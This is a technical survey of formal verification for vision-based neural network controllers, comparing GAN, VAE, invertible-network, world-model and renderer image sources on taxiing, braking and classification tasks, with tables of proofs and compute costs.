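| Composition with the equations of motion | 40 | 383 |
| The same, with two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 |

The earlier method's final region is 175% larger than the two-step method's. In this rerun, the earlier method settled after 22 seconds of simulated taxiing, compared with the 16 seconds Katz and colleagues had found.

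### The emergency braking task

Cai and colleagues then took on a larger problem, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance *d* to the obstacle and the car's speed *v*. A network reads the camera image and outputs a braking force, which determines the deceleration *a*. Every 0.05 seconds,

d becomes d − v Δt, and v becomes v − a Δt.

A conditional GAN trained on images from the CARLA simulator takes the distance and four latent variables as input. Its images have 24 times as many values as those in the taxiing task. One version of the combined generator and controller has 8 convolutional layers. The other has 22, plus two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. Cai and colleagues describe this as the first such analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers.

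The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. When the method analysed one step at a time, it could not prove a single cell safe, even for a car almost at rest 60 m from the obstacle. Rounding causes this failure. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but if it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell. The method then allows the car to be anywhere in that cell, including at its nearest edge, so the car can enter another cell at the next step. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the car could have reached the obstacle 60 m away according to the analysis, although a real car at 0.3 m/s would have travelled no more than 1.5 m.

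Unrolling more steps before each rounding helped considerably. In the results below, "unsafe" means that a simulation starting in the cell ended in a crash.

| Controller | Steps unrolled | Unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 1 | 3,463 | 0 | 6,537 |
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 2 | 3,463 | 384 | 6,153 |
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 3 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
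| Transformer, 10 decisions per second | 3 | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

For the convolutional controller, three steps left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided, and a fourth step would have made the joined network too slow to analyse. Cai and colleagues therefore made the controller decide less often, so that the car moves further between roundings. At 10 decisions per second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, and at 5 it fell to 3.5%. The number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7% and 4.4% respectively. An engineer might accept slightly worse braking for a much more complete proof, but the proof covers only the controller that decides less often.

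The narrow range of the latents limits these results more than the undecided cells do. Cai and colleagues let each of the four latents vary by only 0.01 in either direction. If the latents ranged from −1 to 1 in training, as in the taxiing task, this is one hundred-millionth of the volume of the latent space. In that case, the proofs cover little more than one image for each distance, with almost no variation in the appearance of the road or the other car. Researchers solved the braking task in 2026 with a generator that takes physical inputs.

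### Keeping counterexamples close to the data

A network that classifies photographs of clothing has no state like position or speed, which can be measured and have equations of motion. Nobody has written a formula that separates pictures of sandals from other grids of pixels.

One property that Toledo and colleagues tested requires the network to score "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image a sneaker. The property applies to every possible image, so a tool can refute it with a meaningless one. Most of the counterexamples that ordinary tools found looked like random noise. An engineer can't do much with these failures, because the network will never receive such images in use.

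Toledo and colleagues put a VAE decoder in front of the classifier, which restricted the tools' search to images the decoder can generate. The decoder had two latent variables, each limited to between −3 and 3, a square that contains about 99.5% of samples from a standard normal distribution. Many of the counterexamples found with the decoder were recognisable as boots, trousers or sandals. The tools also found fewer counterexamples with the decoder than without it. The attack DeepFool, for example, succeeded in 56 of 100 runs with the decoder and 74 of 100 without it.

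To measure how close each counterexample was to the data, they reconstructed it with a larger VAE and scored how similar the reconstruction was to the counterexample. The median score was below 0.1 for the noise images found without the decoder and above 0.6 for the counterexamples found with it. The measure probably favours images that come from a VAE, since the counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than real test photographs, but the gap between the two medians is too large for this bias to explain.

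With the decoder joined to the network, the verifier nnenum also proved the property in 25 of its 100 runs (20 properties, five runs each). No tool had proved any of the 20 properties over all possible images. But the decoder had to be tiny, with a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, so that all three verifiers could process it. A decoder of that size generates a narrow range of clothing images, and the proofs cover only that range.

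The only specification of "clothing" in this method is a set of training images. A programmed renderer would need a model of every garment.

### Taking the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, object to verifying through a decoder. It adds many layers to the problem, and any weakness in its drawing distorts the result. If a decoder can't draw beards, for instance, a proof over its images may suggest that beards don't affect the network. They therefore use the decoder for training and for illustrating counterexamples, but not in the proof:

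1. They cut the network under test in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the late layers turn the features into a label.
2. After the early layers, they attach a small *invertible* network, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from its outputs. They train its outputs to serve as the latents of a VAE.
3. They choose a set of latents, such as the straight line between the latents of two photographs that show the same face in different poses.
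4. They run the invertible network backwards to find the matching features, and verify the late layers on those.

For example, with one feature *h* and one latent z = 2h + 1, latent values from 3 to 5 correspond exactly to feature values from 1 to 2. The actual method does the same with 32 to 1,024 features. The verifier skips the early layers, which are often the largest part of the network.

Hanspal and Lomuscio compared this with the usual arrangement on a network that classifies faces as male or female. They posed 100 questions about whether the label stays the same when the head's pose changes.

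| What the verifier works through | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole network | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and whole network | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and whole network | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverse with 32 latents and late layers | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverse with 392 latents and late layers | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

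The verifier was also fast on larger networks. For a ResNet-18 that recognises traffic signs, it proved the property in 96 of 100 queries, taking about 2 seconds for each.

Each row has a different input set, so the higher number of proofs doesn't mean that the network is more robust than the other rows suggest. A point on the line between two latents corresponds to a list of features, and there may be no image with exactly those features. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded the counterexamples into pictures, only 34% of the faces fooled the full network, though 85% of the traffic signs did. A short search near each one raised these figures to 100% and 92%. A real intermediate pose may also lie off the line. They measured how far such poses were from the line and found the distances small for most questions, but a measurement on examples can't show that the line contains every pose.

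The method also works better for a single kind of change than for general variation. When all the latents varied at once by up to 0.01, the verifier could produce proofs for fewer than 10% of the queries. Obtaining a suitable latent space may also require training the network under test together with the VAE, in which case the method cannot check an already trained network without retraining it.

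In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a related design, in which the classifier and the generator share an encoder and the verifier starts from the shared latents. They also trained the classifier to make its bounds tight. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it tolerated image changes 25% larger than a classifier trained on pixel balls did, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. For chest X-rays, the changes were 22% larger. The method learned the variation in X-rays from a collection of scans, whereas a rendering program would need a model of the patient's anatomy.

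### Faces and weather as directions

In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) kept the generator in the proof but reduced the input set to a line in latent space. Their tool, GCERT, represents a change such as closing the eyes as a direction in that space. Moving from a photograph's latents along this direction gradually closes the eyes in the generated image.

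Each direction should change only one thing in the image. To find such directions, GCERT calculates how quickly each pixel changes with each latent, then uses singular value decomposition to extract perpendicular directions with separate effects on the image. A generator of face portraits had about 35 of them. Intermediate images should also change smoothly, so Yuan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps each one near a weighted average of the two end images. By itself, this term would favour a cross-fade, such as an average of two runway views that shows two faint centrelines. The ordinary GAN loss discourages cross-fades because they don't look like real photographs.

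Exact verification is fast when the input set is restricted to a line. A ReLU network maps a straight line to a chain of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Each class score changes at a constant rate along a piece, so if the correct class has the highest score at both ends, it has the highest score everywhere on that piece. The verifier finds the bends and checks the scores at the ends of each piece. For a fixed number of layers, the running time is polynomial in the layer width, whereas exact methods for whole regions can take exponential time.

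On handwritten digits, the largest of four classifiers took under 4 seconds per image to verify. Training with rotated, shifted and resized digits raised the average rotation at which the label provably stayed the same from 72° to 90°. Yuan and colleagues also compared GCERT's pixel ranges with those of DeepG, which bounds rotations by formula. For rotations of up to 30°, the average width was 0.075 with GCERT and 0.120 with DeepG. These widths aren't directly comparable, because DeepG's ranges contain every true rotation, while GCERT's contain only the generator's imitations and would be narrower if the generator missed some rotations. In 10,000 checks of intermediate images, the rotations, shifts and other geometric changes all stayed between those of the two end images. This is good evidence that the line between the end images contains few wrong images, but it doesn't show that the line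 includes all the correct ones.

GCERT is more useful for changes that have no formula. Yuan and colleagues tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They bounded the share of altered images along each line that left the network's decision unchanged.

| Change to one photograph | Share with the same decision |
|---|---|
| Turning the face | 97.6–100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0–98.1% |
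| Size of the nose | 90.3–95.2% |
| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3–69.7% |

An engineer who learns that glasses are the weak point can collect more photographs of people wearing them. To get the same result from a programmed renderer, somebody would have to build a 3D model of each person's face.

To change the weather in an image, GCERT uses CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one style to another. CycleGAN trains on two separate collections, such as sunny and rainy roads, and doesn't need pictures of the same road in both conditions. An additional input sets the strength of the effect. Yuan and colleagues applied the method to 500 dashcam images and checked whether a driving network kept its steering decision.

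| Strength of the effect | Rain, proved | Fog, proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

They used a faster, inexact verifier for these larger images, so some of the failures may come from loose bounds.

Each proof covers one line, and so one change at a time. Fog and rain together would need a two-dimensional set, and the fast exact method would no longer work. In the taxiing task, a single line would cover only one path through the positions and headings. The strength setting also has no physical unit. A proof for fog up to 0.5 can't be compared with the visibility in metres that an airport reports, because nothing in the training connects the two.

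## Learned generators with physical inputs

The random inputs of a GAN, called latents, have no names or units, so a proof over all latents between −0.8 and 0.8 can't be translated into times of day or kinds of weather. Akinwande and colleagues raise this objection to the GANs in the taxiing and braking tasks. The size of the verified range has no physical basis either. In the braking task, Cai and colleagues kept four latents within 0.01 of zero. These latents follow a standard normal distribution, so a random draw of all four lands in that range about four times in a billion.

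Akinwande and colleagues replace the noise with measured quantities. Their *stochastic world model* is a small network that turns a state and a few named latents into one image. In the colour version of the braking task, the state is again distance and speed, and the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. A proof over the whole latent range covers every solar altitude in that scene, but not rain, fog or another street.

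### How the sun's altitude enters the image

The network first draws the scene from the state alone. A linear layer turns the state into a 4 × 4 grid, and three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 × 32. The result has eight *channels*, or grids of numbers, which a last layer mixes into red, green and blue.

The sun's altitude *z* enters only at the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. For a channel *h*, it computes

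FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z),

where γ(z) and β(z) are straight-line functions of z that training fits for each channel. The network applies FiLM twice, first to the eight channels and then to the mixed colours. A final function, tanh, squeezes the result into the permitted range of brightness.

Suppose a channel has the values 0.2 and 0.8 on either side of an edge, and the current altitude gives γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The values become 0.4 and 1.3. The same scaling and shift apply at every position in the channel, so the contrast changes but the edge stays where it was. The latent therefore adjusts the appearance, while the state fixes the geometry. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the latent has no effect until fitting the data requires it.

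With this formula, changing the altitude for a given state only changes how strongly the network mixes eight fixed patterns. The network therefore can't gradually lengthen a shadow as the sun sinks, as happens in reality. It can only fade out a short shadow while fading in a long one.

### Operations that a verifier can bound

Most of the network consists of additions, multiplications by constants, ReLUs and tanh, which standard verifiers handle. Akinwande and colleagues had to choose the normalisation step more carefully. Generators commonly rescale intermediate values to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation does this with averages stored during training, so in the finished network it only multiplies by and adds constants. Layer normalisation computes a mean and standard deviation from each new input and divides by that standard deviation.

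Verifiers compute loose bounds when a layer's values are divided by their own standard deviation. For example, if a layer has two values, d and −d, with d between 0.1 and 0.5, the standard deviation is d and the normalised values are always 1 and −1. A verifier that bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately computes a range for the first normalised value of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.5/0.1 = 5. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used batch normalisation.

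FiLM adds a difficulty because it multiplies γ(z), which depends on the sun, by h, which depends on the state. The verifier bounds this product between planes, using the standard McCormick relaxation. If γ is between 0 and 0.5 and h is between 0 and 1, the true product at the midpoint of both ranges is 0.125, but the planes only bound it between 0 and 0.25. Halving both ranges shrinks this gap to a quarter, so splitting cells works well here.

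### Fidelity compared with the GANs

To train the colour model, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 drives in the CARLA simulator. They stored each of the 13,056 frames with its state and the sun's altitude. The sun's position was fixed during each drive and changed between drives. Training minimised the average pixel difference plus a penalty for low *structural similarity*, a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Training took about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

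They then compared each generator's images with simulator frames that they had kept out of the world models' training.

| Task | Image source | Parameters | Root mean square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
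| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The colour world model has about 130 times fewer parameters than the GAN it replaces. However, the conditions of the braking comparison favour the world models. The colour model received the sun's true altitude for each frame, while the GANs ran with their latents set to zero. Akinwande and colleagues recorded the test frames on separate drives, but in the same simulated town and in the same way as the colour model's training images. Cai and colleagues never published their training data, so the GANs may have learned a somewhat different scene.

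In the taxiing task, the distilled GAN had the advantage instead, because it was distilled from a GAN trained on all the frames, including the test frames. The smallest world model still scored slightly higher. This gain is real but much smaller than in the braking task. Named latents did not contribute to it, because only the colour braking model received one in these tests.

### A new verifier on the old generator

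Akinwande and colleagues changed the verifier as well as the image source. They tested the verifier first on the grey braking task, with the same GAN, the same controller and the same latent range of ±0.01 that Cai and colleagues had used. For each of the 10,000 cells, it works in stages and stops as soon as one of them settles the cell:

1. Simulate thousands of random starts with random latents. If any run ends in a crash, mark the whole cell unsafe.
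2. Bound the car's distance and speed after each step. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero before the lowest possible distance does.
3. Tighten the bounds by optimisation, and split the cell into as many as 36 parts (144 for three of the cells).
4. Unroll several steps into one large network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Work backwards from the obstacle to find the states that could still lead to a crash in the time left, and check that the forward bounds have moved clear of them.

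The second stage passes the bounds directly from one step to the next, which avoids the rounding to whole cells that caused the one-step method of Cai and colleagues to fail.

| Image source | Verifier | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
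| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows differ only in the verifier, so the new verifier fully accounts for deciding the 3,868 open cells. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went on cells that the older method had not proved safe. Unrolling, which had helped Cai and colleagues most, settled just three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it contributes so little. The result is complete for the grid but covers only the tiny range of latents around zero.

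### The colour task

The colour result is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the image source, the verifier and the network under test all changed. The original network estimates distance with a *perception head* that contains an attention layer, which verifiers still bound poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced this head with a convolutional one.

In a test of how the choice of head affects verification, three heads each got 10 GPU-hours on the same colour world model, starting from the same block of cells. The convolutional head yielded 120 proofs, an attention head of similar size 55, and an attention head of the original size 10. This last head, the largest, was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the other two. The network that passed verification is therefore less accurate than the original design allows.

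Nobody has run the older verifier on the world model, or run the colour GAN with the convolutional head, so no experiment isolates the effect of the new image source. The best indirect evidence is that the verification problem with the colour GAN did not fit in an H100's memory, while the problem with the world model did, even with the full-size attention head. Akinwande and colleagues know of no procedure that can handle the colour GAN at 20 decisions per second. At 10 per second, Cai and colleagues analysed most of the grid with it in about 3,600 machine-hours.

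Almost all of the 1,825 undecided cells are ones the verifier has not yet tried. If they are as slow as the last fifth of the grey task, the full grid will also take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The clearest gain from the new source is that each proof covers more. The colour proofs hold for every altitude of the sun from the horizon to the zenith, even if its altitude changes between frames.

### How many cells depend on the network

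The share of decided cells overstates how much these proofs show about vision. In the braking model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² when the network commands no braking and by 7.93 m/s² when it commands full braking. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in a distance of v²/2a, so from 15 m/s it needs about 14 m with full braking and 44 m when none is commanded. The network's output matters only between those distances, because a closer car will crash and a more distant one will stop in time whatever the network does.

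Applying this rule to the whole grid, with a small correction for the time step, gives about 3,775 cells that are safe for any network. About 3,300 others contain a starting state from which even full braking comes too late. That leaves roughly 2,900 cells whose safety depends on the network.

The backward stage settled 3,774 cells in the grey task, almost exactly the number that are safe for any network, which suggests that they are the same cells. All 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved at 20 decisions per second are among them, so those earlier proofs are probably not evidence of whether the network reads the images correctly. By contrast, the new verifier proved about 2,760 of the 2,900 cells whose safety does depend on the network. In the colour task, it proved about 900 such cells, or just under a third.

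### Deterministic world models

Another way to deal with meaningless latents is to remove them. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, train a decoder that takes only the physical state and returns exactly one 96 × 96 grey image for each state. They argue that noise latents widen the input set in ways that more training can't fix. In their pendulum example, changing the GAN's latents moved the pendulum in the image even though the state stayed fixed, so the pixel ranges also covered places where the pendulum could not be.

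Their training loss has two parts:

L = L_rec + λ L_ctrl, with λ = 0.001.

L_rec is the squared pixel error, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in these scenes are dark. L_ctrl is the squared difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and for the true one. It penalises an image that looks right but has an object slightly out of place, if that error changes the controller's commands. But this term fits the generator to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller should retrain the generator too. Akinwande and colleagues avoided this by fitting their model to the images alone.

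Geng and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging a pendulum upright, and braking. They divided the starting states into cells and ran 100 simulations with true images from each cell. They considered a cell successful if every run reached the goal, then counted how many of the successful cells the verifier could prove successful.

They also ran the controller from the same start, once on true images and once on generated ones, and recorded the largest gap between the two paths. Conformal prediction uses a collection of such gaps to compute a bound that the gap in a new run will stay within with 95% probability. Widening the proved range of final states by this bound gives a statistical guarantee for the system with true images.

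| Task | Successful cells proved | Proved after widening | Path gap, GAN | Path gap, deterministic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 85% | 13% | 1.472 | 0.093 |
| Car on a hill | 96% | 94% | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| Pendulum | 93% | 65% | 0.358 | 0.049 |
| Braking | 97% | 97% | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The verifier certified no cell in which a simulation failed. With a GAN whose latents ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, it certified 76% of the successful cells for both the pole and the pendulum. The published GAN scores for the other two tasks are hard to interpret because they imply that the verifier certified every cell, whereas Geng and colleagues write that it labelled every cell unsafe. In either case, verification with the GAN did not distinguish good cells from bad on those two tasks.

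Most of the reduction in the path gap comes from dropping the latents. For the pole, the gap fell from 1.472 to 0.111 radians without the control term and to 0.093 with it. Even 0.093 radians, or 5.3°, is a large gap when the pole must end within 12° of upright. Allowing for it on each side reduces the limit to less than 7°, and most of the proofs fail.

A deterministic model can't represent anything that changes the image but not the state. Suppose half the training images of a state were taken at dawn, when a pixel has brightness 0.2, and half at noon, when it has brightness 0.8. A model trained to minimize squared error learns 0.5, which occurs at neither time. The proof then covers 0.5 but not the values the camera records. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model averages over sensor noise and handles large changes of light, cluttered backgrounds and several moving objects poorly.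 The conformal bound accounts for such errors only to the extent that they occur in the recorded runs.

Their argument against latents is strongest for noise that can move an object. A latent such as the sun's altitude still allows some variation without moving objects, because FiLM can't shift the scene. In a larger version of the braking task, Geng and colleagues add brake strength and base deceleration to the state to model worn brakes and slippery roads. The generator doesn't use either quantity, because neither is visible in the camera image.

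### A compact copy of a programmed renderer

The sun's altitude has a physical meaning in the colour world model because CARLA drew each training frame from a known distance and sun altitude. Training fitted 28,591 parameters to reproduce these frames. The generator is thus a small copy of a programmed renderer for one street, built from operations a verifier can bound. Katz and colleagues had copied a large GAN into a small network for the same reason, but here the original is a simulator with labelled controls.

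An engineer can check such a copy directly, because CARLA can render the frame that the generator should have produced for any distance and sun altitude, whereas no reference image exists for a particular value of GAN noise. The engineer can also replay a failure in the simulator, such as one at 20 m with the sun at 5°. But the copy can vary only the conditions that the simulator varies and somebody recorded, and it inherits any difference between CARLA and a real road.

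Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step. The closest existing work is *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025). Ma, Wu and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 20,000 CARLA images, then on 400 photographs taken by a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. People labelled the vehicle's state in each photograph by hand. The images are greyscale, 8 × 16 pixels, and ten noise latents between −1 and 1 represent lighting, road texture and everything else.

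Their guarantee combines proof with sampling. For each of 2,000 random starting states, a verifier tries to show that the car stays in its lane for a set number of steps under all permitted latents. If it succeeds for a share *q* of *N* states, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random start is safe is at least

q − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.03, so success on every sampled state would guarantee safety for 97% of starts. This carries over to the real car only under the assumption that, for every state and every real condition, some latent produces an image within a fixed distance ε of the photograph. Ma and colleagues assume such an ε but don't measure it.

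The hand labels on the real photographs recorded a state but no named latents. A real-camera version of the world model would need a record of each latent for every frame. The sun's altitude can be calculated from the date, time and location, but cloud, wet asphalt and worn paint would need to be measured.

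## What makes an image source cheap or costly to verify through

Some of the proofs described so far took minutes and others took thousands of GPU-hours. The time depends on the number of varied conditions, the operations that turn those conditions into pixels, the form in which the verifier passes the pixels on, and the sizes of the images and the network under test. Whether people wrote the image source or trained it explains little of the difference.

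### More conditions mean many more cells

A verifier that divides each of *d* conditions into *k* parts has to check kᵈ cells. With 128 parts per condition, as in the taxiing grid, two conditions give 16,384 cells. A camera that can move and turn freely has six conditions, which give about 4.4 trillion cells. At one millisecond per cell, the first grid would take 16 seconds to check and the second about 139 years.

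Nobody uses a grid that fine in six dimensions. The 1.58 million poses that Santa Cruz and colleagues tried for their road sign amount to only about 11 values per condition. Loose bounds are also harder to tighten in six dimensions, because halving a cell's width in every direction produces 64 smaller cells, compared with 4 in two dimensions.

Geometry sometimes reduces the number of variables that determine an image. The formula that Durand and colleagues use to warp a photograph depends on 12 variables, six for the camera's starting pose and six for its movement. If the camera only turns, the six for the starting pose are not needed. Durand and colleagues then vary one component of the movement at a time.

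A verifier can handle much larger networks when only one condition varies. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) follows a line through a generator's latent space, for example to check whether a baldness classifier keeps giving the same answer as a head turns. By soundly approximating part of the calculation, the method handled networks of nearly 100,000 neurons.

A verifier can also leave a condition undivided. Akinwande and colleagues divide only the state into a grid, and each cell starts with the full range of the sun's altitude. This gives fewer cells but looser bounds in each one. In a closed loop, the grid must also cover quantities that the camera doesn't capture, such as the car's speed.

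### Pixels that change together

An interval image gives each pixel its own range, so it loses the link between pixels that change together. If one pixel has brightness *t* and another has brightness 1 − *t*, where *t* runs from 0 to 1, composition gives a sum of exactly 1, while an interval image allows any sum from 0 to 2. The only way to tighten the interval image is to split the range of *t* into smaller cells, and ten equal cells narrow the sum to between 0.9 and 1.1.

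The number of cells needed can grow with the size of the image. In 128 such pairs, the 256 pixels always add up to 128. With *k* cells, the separate ranges allow totals up to 128/*k* above or below the true total, so getting within 1 takes 128 cells for this single condition. A real network gives pixels different weights, which changes the numbers, but errors from many pixels can still add up.

Composition preserves the link between pixels only as well as the verifier's linear bounds do. For example, if two pixels are t² and 1 − t², their sum is always 1, but the source may compute the two squares separately. For t between 0 and 1, the closest parallel lines that enclose t² are t − 0.25 and t, so the verifier can only bound the sum between 0.75 and 1.25. Halving the cell cuts this error to a quarter, but only halves the error of the interval image in the first example.

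The warped photographs of Durand and colleagues lie between the two. The linear bounds on each pixel depend on the camera's movement, so they preserve part of the link between movement and pixel values, although the verifier never analyses the warping formula.

A practical advantage of interval images is that the verifier doesn't need to handle the renderer. It receives the same number of pixel ranges whether the scene has 36 edges or 95,850. Composition requires a sound rule for every operation in the source and enough memory for the source and the network together. The colour GAN in the braking task needed too much memory.

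Closed-loop analysis can lose the link between the state and the steering command in the same way. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues keep it in the taxiing task by replacing the generator and controller, within each cell, with a linear formula for the steering angle plus a margin of error:

1. They simulate the aircraft from random points in the cell and draw a box around where the runs start and end, with some room to spare.
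2. They fit the linear formula to the network's commands inside the box.
3. They set the margin to cover the largest differences between the formula and the network, which a neural network verifier can check.
4. They compute where the aircraft can go under the formula and its margin. If it can leave the box during the step, they enlarge the box and start again.

The formula makes it possible to analyse a controller that acts continuously, for which a step-by-step method would need infinitely many steps. However, it requires solving one more verification problem for each cell.

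### Cheap, loose and jumping operations

A verifier loses no accuracy on additions, multiplications by constants, or ReLUs that stay on or off throughout a cell. Its bounds are looser for products of two varying quantities, and looser still for division when the divisor can come close to zero.

Attention layers combine both problems. They compare parts of an image, turn the comparison scores into weights, and multiply the weights by other varying values. With two scores *a* and *b*, the first weight is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If both scores lie between 0 and 1, the true weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately gets a range of 0.18 to 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. Better rules tighten the bounds on attention layers but don't make them exact.

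Results from the 2026 verification competition are consistent with attention making networks harder to verify. One problem set contains two small vision transformers, which are built around attention and have about 70,000 parameters each. The winning tool proved 123 of the 200 properties. On another set, whose convolutional networks have over 30 times as many parameters, it proved 127 of the 167 properties for which no tool found a counterexample. The sets differ in other ways too, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

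A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The set's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so any incorrect proofs would probably go undetected. On other sets, Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples for ACT.

Discontinuous operations cause a different difficulty. Suppose a pixel is black when *t* is below 0.5 and white when it is above. A cell from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the full range from black to white, and so does a cell from 0.4999 to 0.5001. Smaller cells reduce the share of the conditions that the jump affects, but the range stays just as wide in any cell that contains the jump.

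When several conditions vary, a jump happens along a surface that cuts through many cells. A flat boundary across a grid with 128 parts per condition passes through at least 128 cells when two conditions vary, and at least 34 billion when six do. Each edge in the scene adds such boundaries for every pixel it can cross. Jumps happen when one surface moves out from behind another and, with sorting by depth, when two objects change places in the order. Soft edges, like the ramps in Yang and Rinard's road scene, turn a jump into a steep slope, which smaller cells can handle.

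### Why diffusion models are hard

Many current image generators are *diffusion models*, which use a network trained to predict the noise mixed into real images, as *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Text-to-image models also feed the prompt into the network through attention layers.

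Every step adds another copy of a large network for the verifier to analyze. If each copy makes the bounds 10% wider relative to the true range, they are about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. A closed loop would repeat all 50 steps for every image.

The noise is a second obstacle. If the model works directly on pixels, a 64 × 64 colour image starts from 12,288 random values, and the standard procedure adds fresh noise at each step. That is too many values for a verifier to cover by splitting their ranges. Fixing the noise would leave one image for each condition, but the verifier would still have to analyse the whole chain of steps. Katz and colleagues trained a small network to copy the images of a large GAN. Doing the same for a diffusion model would remove the chain, but the proof would then cover only the copy.

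Work that provides guarantees for diffusion models has tended to use statistics instead of sound bounds. For example, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, which allow a small chance of being wrong.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does carry an analysis through many denoising steps. It limits how much a change in one pixel can affect each step, then combines these limits with methods from differential privacy, where random noise hides the effect of small changes. However, its diffusion model cleans up a possibly altered photograph before it goes to a classifier. The certificate covers small changes to that photograph, not every image the model could generate from a range of conditions.

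Other learned generators are easier to adapt. *VeriFlow* (2024) presents one designed for verification. It is a *flow model*, a generator built from invertible steps, and it restricts the proof to images that resemble the training data. In one example, the property to prove is that a classifier is confident whenever it labels such an image 0 or 9.

### Image size and the network under test

Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples its pixels. This increases the computation needed for verification most directly in a source such as Santa Cruz and Shoukry's runway camera, which needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. Most studies therefore use tiny images. In the taxiing task, preprocessing reduces 216,000 colour values to 128 grey ones, which also removes detail that the controller might have used.

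Verification time also depends on the network being tested. In runs described by Ladner and colleagues, the winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. For networks trained to resist changes of 2/255, it ran out of time on 658 images with a standard network and 1,433 with a wider one. For networks trained to resist changes of 8/255, the figures were 134 and 132, so width made almost no difference.

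The number of ReLUs that could be either on or off is often a better guide to how hard verification will be than the network's total size. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more of these undecided ReLUs. This makes the problem harder, even though the input set and the correct verdict stay the same. An engineer who trains a generator for verification can instead aim for a network in which most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a cell.

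### Reported costs

These figures come from the studies described earlier. Where a row lists latents, they vary in addition to the state.

| Image source | Image size | Varied conditions | Compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-road camera model (Yang and Rinard) | 32 × 32, grey | 2 | 15 hours on 40 processors | Error bound for every cell |
| Runway lines drawn by ReLUs (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | 16 × 16, binary | 4 | 76 seconds per cube | At most 600 of 4,096 cubes checked |
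| Triangle mesh (Habeeb and colleagues) | 49 pixels wide, colour | 3 | Just over 3 days | 10.5 m of flight proved safe |
| Gaussian splats, pine trees (Li and colleagues) | Up to 200 × 200, colour | 1 | 82 minutes | Pixel bounds only, 2.3 times the sampled spread |
| Warped photographs (Durand and colleagues) | 32 × 32, colour | 1 | 31 minutes per image for the bounds, on a laptop | 7% certified for a yaw of 0–5° |
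| Small decoder (Serrano and colleagues) | 16 × 16 | 2 | 208 hours | 218 of 400 cells proved |
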